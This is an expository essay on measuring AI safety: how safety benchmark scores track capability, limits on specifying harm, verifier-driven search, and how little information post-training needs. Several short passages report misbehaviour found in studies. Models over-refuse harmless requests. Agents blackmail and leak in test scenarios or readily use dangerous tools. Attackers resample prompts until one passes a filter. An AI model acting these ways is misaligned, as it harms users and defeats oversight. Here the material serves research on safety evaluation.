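If applying a specification takes understanding, more capable models should do better on many safety tests even if their inclinations are no better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety scores follow general ability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's results to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a model with half a billion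 parameters scored −7.56.

Ren's team then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and the team counted anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

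| Safety benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
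| Calibration error | Matching stated confidence to actual accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely tied to general ability. ETHICS and Sycophancy both concern a model's values, but only ETHICS scores tended to rise with general ability. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is morally relevant, while Sycophancy tests how it responds when a user wants to hear something untrue. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of propensity often do not. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because they found that plausible arguments were poor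 at predicting which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

The result can depend on the choice of metric. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. If one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, and another is right 95% of the time and always states 95%, both are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Lower is better, so using the Brier score to measure calibration would make the more accurate model look better calibrated.

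None of these correlations shows that safety training makes a model more capable. They come from comparing different models, and a larger model trained on more text may do better on both kinds of test. The ranking on ETHICS had a correlation of 81.6% with the amount of computation used in training. The study also found correlations of 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench among base models, which safety training can't have caused because base models have had none.

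Shared understanding is a more likely explanation for results on benchmarks like ETHICS. A model has to follow a short story to notice that someone in it has broken a promise, and it needs the same skill for ordinary reading comprehension. How safety training affects capability is a separate question. Researchers have to compare the same model before and after training to answer it, and they sometimes find losses.

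### Recognising risk and acting safely

Later studies have repeated the comparison with newer models and more benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with each other.

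One example comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. The model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Knowledge can also make a score worse. Another benchmark has models guess from age, education, race and other details whether someone earns more than $50,000, and gives them lower scores if their answers differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may produce larger differences.

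Refusal was an exception, because a single underlying ability did not explain the scores well. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Developers therefore can't count on more capable models to have the right level of caution. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks resembled each other more if both used a language model as the judge, whether or not they were meant to measure the same thing. Some of the correlations may therefore reflect how the tests work more than they reflect safety.

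A smaller study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), examined judging separately from acting, testing up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each is unsafe, much as a classifier applying a policy does. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and on unsafe ones, correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation for recognising safe records alone was only 0.16.

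Conduct had no such consistent link with knowledge. Wang's team measured knowledge by combining MMLU with a test of graduate-level science. This score correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but only at 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, meaning more knowledgeable models tended to do worse there. With 40 models instead of 21, that correlation was only −0.16, and the samples are too small to settle whether the relationship is real.

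Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable models in the group, did well on a test of acting safely but poorly on a test of judging safety. It had the best score among 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it labelled only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can do well on it through lack of skill. R-Judge has a similar weakness, since a program that labels every record unsafe, with no understanding of the content, scores 0.69 on the main metric and beats five of the 21 models with valid results.

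*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous tools in simulated tasks, is consistent with the results on conduct. Safety on this benchmark had a correlation of only about 0.10 with LMArena ratings, which come from users' votes on which model gives the better reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the models most likely to use the dangerous tools, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less likely to use them.

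Knowledge therefore seems to help a model recognise violations more than avoid them. So a more capable model may be a better choice for a classifier that reads a policy, but its capability is no reason for a developer to trust it as an agent.

### Young's limits on specification

Robin Young argues that even an excellent reader would have a problem, because no specification can contain everything there is to know about harm. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) makes this argument for any system where harm is "external" to the specification. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) states it as an inequality,

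I(O; I) < H(O)

where O is the truth about what is harmful, H(O) is the uncertainty about it, and I(O; I) is the mutual information between that truth and the specification I. Young derives the inequality from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source, together with the assumption that harm is external.

The derivation is weaker than it looks because information theory guarantees only that I(O; I) is at most H(O). The difference between them is H(O | I), the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the specification. To rule out equality, one has to assume that some uncertainty always remains, which is the conclusion. Something can be external to a specification in the ordinary sense and still be fully recorded in it, just as a notebook can contain the correct result of a coin toss. Young's argument works only if "external"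 already means that the specification lacks some of the information.

Every specification of harm may well be incomplete, but the inequality doesn't show by how much. If harm consisted of 1,000 independent yes-or-no verdicts, each equally likely to go either way, a list of 999 of them would be incomplete but still contain 99.9% of the information.

Nor does a gap in the text have to be a gap in the reader's knowledge. If K is what the reader already knows and can observe, then

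I(O; I, K) = I(O; I) + I(O; K | I)

The last term is the information the reader adds. It would be zero for a system that had learned about harm only from its specification, and no cleverness could supply what was missing. A language model has also read a great deal about injuries, lawsuits and broken promises, and it can see the case it is judging. The length of an adequate specification therefore depends on its reader. Suppose the 1,000 verdicts followed from one of 1,024 equally likely moral codes, each giving a different set of verdicts, and the reader knew every code in full. Ten bits would then be enough to identify the right one.

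The same point applies to a related theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). The theorem sets a minimum on how much information a reward function must contain about what people really want to be safe for a capable agent to pursue. This minimum depends in part on how reliably an agent that understands its surroundings could bring about each outcome. The proof assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning how bad one outcome is gives no information about any other. Human values have more structure, so someone who knows that people object to broken arms can guess how they feel about broken legs.

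Young proposes dividing I(O; I) by H(O) to get a "Safety-CapabilityRatio". This ratio is the share of the uncertainty about harm that the specification removes. Despite its name, it doesn't include any measure of capability, so a model could become much more powerful without changing it. Young suggests estimating the uncertainty from how often people disagree about ethical cases. Such estimates would have to separate disagreements where the concept is unclear from those where someone misread the question.

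Young's other limit is computational. To check that it has understood its instructions, a system must find a combination of meanings for the ambiguous terms that fits all the constraints. If each term has two possible meanings, 20 terms give about a million combinations, and 100 give about 10³⁰. Young proves that a simplified form of this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of terms grows. This result is about the worst cases, and programs often solve large problems of this type in practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects similar results, including one that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program satisfies a given alignment property on all possible inputs. These results rule out general guarantees, but a classifier that only has to judge one reply, and may occasionally be wrong,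 has an easier task.

Young proposes relying less on understanding and physically limiting what a machine can do, as a circuit breaker does by responding only to current. A cap on the force of a robot arm needs only a sensor and a switch, and persuasion can't override it. But this kind of limit applies to good and bad uses alike. An arm limited to 50 newtons could not lift a 10-kilogram box, which weighs 98 newtons, but it could still hand a patient the wrong pills.

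## Specifications used as tests in a search

A cap on force can only limit what a robot arm does, but a computer can also search for a solution using a rule it can check. It generates candidates and tests each one against the rule until one passes. This is the strongest argument that specifications add capability, because a generator with a good test can succeed far more often than the same generator without one.

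Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, argued that producing answers is easy and selecting the right one is hard. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, so if each could be any of 50 signs, there are about 2⁷³ possibilities. Ashby calculated that if each left or right turn of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air is read as a binary digit, they spell out the equation over 100,000 times a second. A doodling child might also write it, but would just as readily write that the sum is 2. Ashby took intelligence to be the power to select, which the child lacks. He wanted to build "devices that, supplied with a little intelligence, will emit a lot".

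Ashby argued that a machine can outdo its designer at selection. To the obvious objection that it can select only what its designer made it select, he replied that a medieval engineer could have made the same argument about physical work. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because the burning coal turns the wheels. Selection can also happen in two stages. For example, someone who knows two plumbers picks one, which is a one-bit choice, and a secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit choice.

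In Ashby's main example, which reads like a modern specification, a government wants fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year. A machine would reject one arrangement of society after another until all three conditions held. Ashby had already built a much smaller machine of this kind, the Homeostat, which tried random settings from a stock of about 300,000 until four needles stayed in their central positions.

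### The arithmetic of generate-and-test

The method has four steps:

1. Someone writes a specification that a program can check.
2. A generator proposes a candidate.
3. A verifier accepts or rejects it.
4. After a rejection, the generator tries again, until the verifier accepts something or the budget runs out.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the verifier never makes a mistake, the chance of success within N attempts is

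1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. The generator hasn't improved, but the test lets the search become more reliable by using more computation, somewhat as a measurement lets the Szilard engine turn heat into work.

Choosing one candidate in 100 takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. A verifier that checks candidates one at a time provides this information slowly, because a rejection that was 99% likely contains almost none. Ashby pointed out that selection is fastest when "accept" and "reject" are equally likely. A test that could rule out half of the remaining candidates at each step would find the right one among 100 in at most seven steps.

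A search can take far fewer trials if its test judges parts of a candidate separately. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 settings and 100 possible values for each. Testing every combination could take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. If the test can check each setting by itself, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second.

Each additional bit that the search must supply doubles the number of attempts needed. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a search of 500 attempts succeeds about once in two million searches. If the generator has no chance of success, making more attempts doesn't help.

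### Proofs judged by a checker

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a proof as correct only if it compiles without errors, leaves no step unproved and contains the original statement word for word. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) also limits proofs to three standard axioms. Without these checks, a system could prove an easier theorem or assume what it was supposed to prove.

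Leang and colleagues trained a model to write Lean proofs and tested it on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American competition for undergraduates. Each attempt started from scratch. The model solved 48 problems when allowed 32 attempts per problem, 59 with 64 attempts, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048.

This growth is much slower than the formula predicts for problems of equal difficulty. Solving 48 of 672 problems in 32 attempts would imply a 0.23% chance of success per attempt, and 2,048 attempts would solve 99% of the problems instead of the actual 14%. The model solves some problems easily and has almost no chance on others, so extra attempts soon solve few additional problems.

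Using a better generator can help more than making extra attempts. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) compared two sizes of another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, on 85 PutnamBench problems. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 40% of the problems, using 16% less computation than the 8-billion-parameter version needed to solve 20%.

The best results come from systems that learn from each rejection. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gives general-purpose language models a Lean file to edit. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors and remaining goals. When the model submits a proof, a separate program checks it against the original statement. If the proof fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. The table compares h1 with Leang and colleagues' prover and two systems from a January 2026 leaderboard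 reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

| System | Budget per problem | Solved, out of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover | 32 attempts | 48 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 2,048 attempts | 93 |
| Aleph Prover | $23 on average, limit $100 | 500 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 days of time on an H20 chip | 581 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | about $1.08 | 598 |
| Aleph Prover | $68 on average, limit $1,400 | 668 |
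| h1 with GPT-5.5 | about $17.86, including repeated attempts | 672 |

All these systems could check proofs with Lean, so the verifier can't explain the differences between them. Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with an earlier loop, AxProverBase, using the same model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a limit of $20 per problem. AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 problems, and h1 solved 69. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 lets the model fix one part at a time and look things up as it works. This is close to Ashby's point about judging parts separately, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

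Some of the models may have seen PutnamBench solutions in training, and Moalla and colleagues say they can't measure how much this helped. Such exposure is less likely to explain success on newer problems. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad for about $8 each. It also settled eight of 236 research problems that a public collection listed as open.

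The same search showed that a specification can be wrong. In several cases h1 found a short disproof of a famous conjecture because someone had translated it into Lean incorrectly. Grigori Perelman had proved the Poincaré conjecture two decades earlier, but the Lean version was missing a condition and was therefore false. The checker correctly accepted disproofs of the statements as written, but those weren't the statements mathematicians had in mind.

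### Programs judged by tests

Programmers usually check code by running it on a set of examples, and a wrong program can pass them all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what this does to a search. If the verifier accepts correct candidates with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, the chance of delivering a correct answer after N attempts is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

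Here a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. As N grows, the chance of success approaches a/s.

Suppose again that p is 1%, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 correct and 495 wrong answers pass, so only 17% of accepted answers are right. The search's success rate reaches this ceiling after a hundred attempts and is no higher after a million. The table gives the ceiling for other error rates.

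| Wrong answers accepted | Highest possible success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |

The verifier has to be more accurate when correct answers are rarer. If 10% of the generated answers are correct and the verifier accepts 5% of the wrong ones, at most 69% of the answers it accepts would be correct.

Real test suites can be much worse than this. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but failed more thorough tests. The share ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models tend to make subtler mistakes, which simple tests miss.

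Even so, a strong model can beat any amount of search with a weak one. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, and their wrong programs pass at the two rates above. The weak model's accepted programs are then right 88% of the time, so no number of attempts lets it match a single untested attempt by the strong model. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on HumanEval and a similar benchmark. They also calculated the best number of attempts when delivering a faulty program does damage. It was often below ten even when computation was free, because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and programs accepted late are more often wrong.

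When tests rarely accept wrong programs, success is limited instead by whether the generator can write a correct one. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, Iyengar used the public examples to check programs by older models from the Llama 3 and Gemma families. One unit of budget was enough to generate one program with the smallest Llama model. The success rate rose from 2.9% with 4 units to 7.1% with 16, 11.0% with 64 and 15.3% with 256. Most of the problems were never solved by any of the models.

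A verifier can also lower performance. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults in open-source software. One AI agent repaired 32.5% of the faults in Iyengar's sample on its first attempt. When a language model checked each repair and blocked those it rated unlikely to work, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the check also blocked good repairs and the agent could not try again.

Being able to recognise a correct answer can matter more than generating one. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, a small Llama 3 model given 10,000 attempts at each produced at least one correct answer for 98% of them, but picking the most common answer got only 43% right. A perfect verifier would therefore raise accuracy by 55 percentage points with the same model and the same computation. For these problems, though, a perfect verifier would normally be an answer key, written by someone who had already solved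 them. The proof checker Lean is a much better example of a specification adding something new, because it can verify a proof that nobody has found before.

### Whether a test for harm can drive a search

A theorem's statement describes the wanted result completely enough to guide a search, but most safety rules don't. If a machine has ten equally likely outputs, one correct and four harmful, finding the correct one takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information. A perfect filter for the harmful outputs supplies log₂ (10/6), or 0.7 bits. The other 2.6 bits have to come from some test of usefulness.

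The filter can still save the user effort. A user who tests each output needs ten tries on average without the filter and six with it, although the machine makes ten draws either way. A constraint shortens a search only if it excludes more failures than successes, although Ashby held that any constraint does so by narrowing the range of possibilities. If half of all correct programs break a safety rule, enforcing the rule lengthens a search from an average of 100 attempts to 200.

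In ordinary use, very few candidates are harmful, so a harm test does even less to find useful ones. If 99% of a model's replies are harmless and 1% are useful, removing the harmful ones raises the share of useful replies to 1.01% at most.

But Ashby's conditions on unemployment, crime and income are also constraints, and his machine was supposed to solve an economic problem by satisfying them. A constraint can guide a search when few candidates satisfy it, and few arrangements of society meet all three of his conditions. A parked car satisfies "Do not hit anyone", but "Reach the hospital within ten minutes without hitting anyone" rules out nearly everything a bad driver might do. A search that found a driver who met this second requirement in an accurate simulator would have found a skilled one.

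A demanding safety specification could help a model write programs that it would rarely get right in one attempt. For example, the specification might require a program to sort records correctly and come with a proof that it never reveals a password. Proof checkers can check such programs, and Moalla and colleagues expect their lessons about searching with feedback to carry over to software verification.

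There is no such checker for harm in general. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards based on fixed rules, such as a check for the correct answer, from those that a trained model assigns. They describe training on human feedback as suited to broad qualities like harmlessness. A long search tends to find outputs that an imperfect evaluator wrongly accepts, and they warn against optimising too hard against such evaluators.

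Adding more judges may not help, because judges often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models. If judges of harm share mistakes as often, a majority vote would pass many of the harmful replies that a single judge would pass.

Attackers can also use generate-and-test. If each prompt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who tries 500 prompts has about a 99% chance of getting at least one through. The test itself can also be misused. For example, a poisoner could find poisonous molecules with the same program that a chemist uses to screen them out.

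### What each part supplies

For a fixed model, testing usually adds little information compared with what the model already has. Picking one particular 100-token reply from all those possible with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 1,561 bits. If a language model writes that reply on 1% of attempts, the search needs to supply only 6.6 of those bits. Most tasks have many acceptable replies, so the total is smaller in practice, but the model still supplies most of the information.

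Those last few bits can determine whether the search succeeds. In the 500-attempt example, success drops from 99% to 1% without the verifier. It also drops to 1% with a budget of one attempt, and to zero without a generator. Because the result depends on the verifier, the budget and the generator together, there is no single correct way to divide the credit among them.

Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Intelligence Amplification*, based on Ashby's work, attributes the amplified intelligence to the choice of criterion and the construction of the machine. Ashby's analogy of a stoker suggests that the criterion deserves less credit, because the power comes from the coal. In a search, computation and a trained generator take the place of the coal.

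The gain also lasts only as long as the model is allowed repeated attempts. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, made part of it permanent by training models on answers that a verifier had accepted. They chose questions that a model first got wrong and then got right within eight more attempts. Llama-3.1-8B had 913 such questions in the training set of a logic test. After training on its own accepted answers to them, its accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 71% with one attempt each. Qwen2.5-7B had only 63 and showed no clear improvement. The test was multiple-choice, so some accepted answers were probably lucky guesses.

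## How much information post-training needs

Liu, Qian and Chen trained models on answers that a verifier had accepted, which stored the result of a search in the models' weights. Researchers can estimate how many bits such training needs to store. If the number is very small, the training can't have supplied much knowledge. This is probably the best quantitative argument that guidance only directs abilities a model already has.

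The number of bits needed to convey guidance depends on what the receiver already knows. A language model can compress a page of text into far fewer bits than a plain text file uses, because it predicts many of the words. Arithmetic coding uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a word to which the model assigned probability p, so a word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Anyone with the same model can recover the page exactly from the compressed version. An instruction that the model would have predicted therefore takes almost no bits to convey.

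### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on only 1,000 examples and found that it followed instructions well. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment training mainly teaches it which formats to use when interacting with people. Their proposal became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

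Other researchers found support for it in different ways. Some adapted models by training small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, that have less than 1% as many parameters as the model. Others got pre-trained models to follow instructions with a carefully written prompt, without changing the weights.

The superficial alignment hypothesis didn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities", so people could accept the same results and still disagree about it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes several such disputes. Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues, and separately Nathan Lambert, took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance. They found that on many tasks performance kept rising with more training. Runjin Chen and colleagues counted knowledge as superficial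 only if a model could show it after retraining of its output layer alone, and found that mathematical reasoning required more than that.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne's team replaced the vague terms with the length of a program. A task, T, consists of possible inputs, their probabilities and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average:

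C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program that can also use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length. The information the model contains about the task is how much shorter this program is than the shortest one that can't use the weights. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks that are complex on their own need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available.

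The definition doesn't specify how short the program must be or how well it must perform. This resolves part of the dispute with the critics, because a task may need few bits to reach 70% accuracy and far more to reach 95%.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so experiments give only upper limits on its length. One earlier method compressed the changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per weight, or 3 billion bits for a model with 3 billion weights. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed only about 30 million bits to store their largest training set, and anyone with the original model and that data can repeat the fine-tuning. Using this shorter description takes more computation, since the user has to run the training again.

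### From bytes to gigabytes

The experiments used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo3, with 7 billion or 32 billion. The three tasks were GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren; translation from English to French; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a computer can check, such as "do not use commas".

Each program was a Python script plus compressed training examples, a trained adapter or a compressed prompt. The count included the script and its data, but not standard software libraries or the procedure that produced the program.

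On GSM8K, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the larger Olmo3 model to 72.2%. Much of a program this short is ordinary code, because the scripts alone took between about 2,000 and 8,400 bits. Reaching 78.4%, about six points higher, took 151 kilobytes, or about 275 times as much, and even the largest programs did not improve much on that score. These results support the hypothesis at moderate levels of performance, but they support its critics near the highest scores.

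Translation showed a similar early gain. With 3,992 bits, the smaller Olmo3 model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 22.6 to 34.4.

Some pre-trained models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores:

| Pre-trained model and task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | about 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo3 7B, IFEval | 68.5% | about 3 megabytes |
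| SmolLM3, GSM8K | 58.4% | about 6.2 gigabytes |

The last program was about as large as SmolLM3 itself, whose 3 billion 16-bit weights take up 6 gigabytes, so fine-tuning had in effect replaced the whole model. But pre-training still mattered, since with random weights instead of pre-trained ones, the best program for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 scored only 1.1% on GSM8K.

The versions that the developers had already post-trained were far easier to adapt. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, made little further difference to them. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K also rose to 82.8%. However, the developers' post-training had included data related to both GSM8K and IFEval, so the weights may already have contained information that a program would otherwise have had to supply. SmolLM3's post-training data came to about 150 gigabytes, and the length of the programs reflects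 only what remained to be added after that training.

### Thirteen trained numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller update. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. LoRA keeps each matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, even the smallest standard LoRA adapter contains about 3 million numbers.

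The new method, TinyLoRA, uses the update

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W itself and describe the directions in which it has the strongest effect. The main experiments used the two strongest directions. P₁ to Pᵤ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share. Each number controls the strength of a fixed adjustment built from directions already in the model.

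Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. The model tried each problem four times per pass and received a reward when its final answer was correct. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised its score from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers it scored 95%, although another passage in the paper says that 120 numbers recovered 95% of the *improvement*. Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

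They suggest that a model has to absorb more irrelevant information when it trains on written solutions than when it trains on rewards. A written solution contains many choices of wording, and nothing marks which of them matter. A reward for a right or wrong answer contains at most one bit, so 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, provide at most 90,000 bits in total. Features of an answer unrelated to success tend to cancel out over many attempts.

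The 15-point gain needs caution because a table in the same paper gives the same model an untrained score of 88.2% under other settings. In that table, training 13 numbers raised the score to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. The table's baseline comes from another study, and its training used harder problems. Test settings seem to have changed the starting score almost as much as training changed the score in the main experiment.

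The gains were larger on harder tests. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers, and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights.

The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the 26 bytes are only part of the information needed to turn a pre-trained model into one that solves these problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because of differences in architecture or pre-training. All the tests were in mathematics.

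### What a short update guarantees

A very small update can't store many memorised answers. If each answer takes ten bits, a 26-byte update has room for about 20. A model that does well on thousands of problems after such an update must be using something more general, most of which was already in its weights.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this reasoning into a guarantee about new problems. If an update takes C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

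true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

where m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled for each. The guarantee gets weaker as the update gets longer, because there are more possible updates and so a greater chance that one of them fits the training problems by luck.

In the mathematics experiment, the update took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training problems. With 64 answers per problem and 95% confidence, the formula subtracts about 8.6 percentage points. Estimating training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems lowers the guarantee by another 2.2 points. An update 100 times as long would make the 8.6-point penalty about ten times as large, leaving almost no guarantee.

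To get such short updates, Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" version of Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA adapter. A "student" version of the same model then learned from the teacher's word-by-word feedback on its answers. The student's TinyLoRA adapter had 3,984 numbers, and the researchers rounded each to one of five values. The final updates were 3,426 to 7,987 bits long. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy.

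Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model new capabilities that generalise beyond the training data. This is right if capability means reliability, since users can expect more correct answers to new questions of the same kind. But some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, which the database task enforced strictly. The theorem is also about average success, so it doesn't resolve the separate dispute over whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

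### Why a few bits can add capability

The length of an update doesn't show how hard it was to find. A safe's six-digit combination contains about 20 bits, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations. Knowing the combination adds nothing to what is in the safe, but it lets a person open the safe without that search. Similarly, a laboratory that publishes a 26-byte update gives away the result of a training run.

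Zhu and colleagues rely on this difference between finding an update and storing it. The large teacher does much of the searching, but the formula counts only the student's short update. When they trained the small adapter by reinforcement learning without a teacher, the guarantee was 15% lower on average. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise count only the finished program, although making it can require a large data set and many training runs.

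Program length also does not measure running time. A program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search could be only a few kilobytes long, so perfect chess has low complexity under the definition even without a model, although no computer could finish the search.

Some short messages also contain exactly the knowledge that a model lacks. A ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, so 26 bytes could hold six of them. If a model had every step of a procedure right except for one temperature, a correction of a few bits could make the procedure work.

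Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to judge whether releasing a model's weights is dangerous, by measuring how much the weights shorten the program needed for a harmful task. If that program would be very long without the model but only a few hundred bytes long with it, release may be dangerous, because someone who obtains the weights needs very little else, provided they can find the short program.

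### What models represent and what they answer

Short updates are easier to explain if a model already represents the information it needs and training changes only how it uses that information. Laubrock (2026) tested this idea in *Represented but misread* by having six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Laubrock compared their answers with the results of probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, whatever the model answers.

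Such judgments can be scored by picking an AI text and a human text at random and checking how often the judge rates the AI text as more AI-like. Guessing gives 50%. The median probe scored 83% on short chat messages, 97% on newspaper articles and over 99% on textbook summaries. The models' own answers often scored close to 50%, and some scored well below it, meaning those answers tended to rate the human text as more AI-like. A classifier based on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the relevant clues were not hard to find.

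Post-training made the answers worse on average. Gemma 3 12B, for example, fell from 88% to 68% on textbook summaries. Across the six model families, the average drop was large enough to take a judge from 50% to about 40%. The effect depended on the model and the prompt, and only 8 of 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three of Laubrock's prompts.

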